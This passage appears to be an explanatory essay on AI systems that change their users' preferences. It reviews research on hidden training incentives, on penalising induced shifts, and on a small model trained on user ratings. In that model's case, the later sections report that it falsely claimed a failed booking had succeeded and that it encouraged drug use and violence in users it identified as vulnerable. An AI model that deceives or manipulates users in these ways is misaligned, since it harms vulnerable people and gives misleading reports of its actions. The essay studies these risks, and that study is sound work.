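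Kanwal and Tran think ParetoUD would usually recommend doing nothing. Their approach at least allows an assistant to teach, but they leave open how to measure preferences, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. Whether a draft at 8 is acceptable depends on those choices. They report no experiments. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a population, where the effect also depends on who influences whom.

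A practical way to test whether the writer learned something is to vary the quality of the draft while keeping it equally formal. If a draft that puts the request first changes how she writes a month later, and one that buries the request does not, she is responding to something useful. If both change her writing equally, the formality itself is probably the cause. This test wouldn't settle which preference should count, but it would give people who hold the three views the same facts to argue about.

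### Influence that nobody trained for

An assistant that writes formal drafts can make its users more formal as a side effect, even if nothing in its training rewarded that influence. Training selects for influence if versions of the system that influence people more get better scores and are therefore more likely to be kept. Carroll and colleagues deliberately use "incentive" for both because either can harm the user, but the remedies are different. A developer may be able to fix a side effect by changing the style of the drafts. If training selects for influence, however, training may produce the same effect in another way.

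The autocomplete experiments can't show whether training would select for influence, because the researchers wrote the bias into the model's instructions. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how such selection can begin by accident. A recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by making them easier to predict. If it is trained only on the next click, it may never learn the second method. Krueger and colleagues describe the incentive in this case as present but hidden, and say a seemingly harmless change to the training can reveal it.

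They tested this with a game in which a simple program repeatedly plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating earns a full point more in the next. A program trained to maximize only its current reward should therefore defect, and with ordinary training it did. The researchers then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Many of the programs learned to cooperate, although the reward for each move was the same as before, because those that happened to cooperate earlier were earning the extra point when the researchers compared scores.

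In a simulated news recommender, the same kind of selection among copies made predictions accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. The simulation assumed that recommendations change interests, so the new result was only that selection increased the change.

A writing tool could reproduce this set-up without anyone intending it. Suppose a company trains several assistants on one email at a time, then keeps whichever needs the least editing after three months. If a formal assistant has made its users more formal, its drafts will need fewer edits by then, and the company will keep it. As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the programs between environments, so that no program benefited from changes it had made itself. For writing tools, this would mean regularly giving each user a different assistant. Rotation largely worked in the game but not in the news simulation.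 It also can't prevent assistants from changing users as a side effect, because if all the assistants are formal, users will become more formal whichever one they get.

Krueger and colleagues usually prefer removing a system's incentive to change people to adding an incentive to keep them the same, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. The writer who learned to put her request first could still have learned this with an assistant that was not rewarded for teaching her.

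### Predicting and penalising a shift

Another approach is to predict the shift before releasing the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model on past recommendations and clicks to estimate how users' preferences change. They used it to simulate how the same users' preferences would change under a new recommender, then compared the result with a "safe" course of preferences. Candidates included the preferences users started with and the way their preferences would develop without the system, which the researchers approximated with random recommendations.

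The penalty is the value of the chosen items under the preferences the system produced, minus their value under the safe preferences. It subtracts satisfaction that exists only because the user has changed. If the writer, now at 5, gets another draft at 8, she loses 3 points by her new standard and 6 by her old one, so the penalty is 3 points. With this penalty, an assistant would gain nothing from making her easier to please.

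In simulations, the estimated preferences were almost as accurate as those calculated with full knowledge of how the users worked. By the researchers' measure, a recommender that planned far ahead did 35 percent worse than one that considered only the next choice, and the next-choice recommender did 40 percent worse than one trained with the penalty. But the users were simulated, and the researchers assumed they knew how preferences lead to clicks. The corresponding assumption for edits would be that *k*, how thoroughly each user edits, is known, but edits alone can't reveal it.

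The penalty also applies to good changes, because a writer who has learned something useful moves away from the safe preferences just as a manipulated one does. The researchers accept this limitation and treat a large shift as a reason to investigate.

### Manipulation learned from user feedback

Unlike a recommender, which chooses from existing items, a language model can write whatever gets a good reaction. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that simulated users gave its latest replies. Before this training, the model had already been trained for safety and behaved well in nearly all of the test situations.

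The model learned to manipulate users within a few rounds. In one task, it tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed out of the user's sight. Admitting the error tended to get a thumbs-down, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who rewarded encouragement. Training clearly selected for manipulation, since the behaviour emerged and grew as the ratings improved.

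The researchers then made only 2 percent of the simulated therapy users vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and encouraged them, while treating everyone else appropriately. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training had little effect on the behaviour. Removing conversations that another model flagged as harmful worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

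These results show what behaviour training can produce when the feedback rewards it, but not how often real people give such feedback, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies. They also made the vulnerable users easy to spot by having another model describe them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model was small even for 2024, so its exact behaviour is a poor guide to current systems. Williams and colleagues argue that the imperfect feedback, rather than their training method, caused the manipulation, and they expect more powerful training to make it more effective. Micah Carroll co-wrote this paper and the 2022 and 2024 papers on changing preferences, so the three are less independent than they might appear.

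Training on edits rewards different behaviour from training on ratings. A user who always accepts the draft gives the assistant an edit cost of zero whatever it writes, so training on edit cost provides no incentive to improve her drafts. If the assistant could recognise such users, it could keep writing their drafts in whatever style is easiest for it to produce and adapt only to people who edit. Nobody appears to have tested this with real edits, and the effect would be easy to miss. If the writing of 2 percent of users became 3 points more formal and everyone else's stayed the same, average formality would rise by only 0.06 points. To detect this influence, a developer would have to compare drafted and unaided writing separately for the users who edit least.
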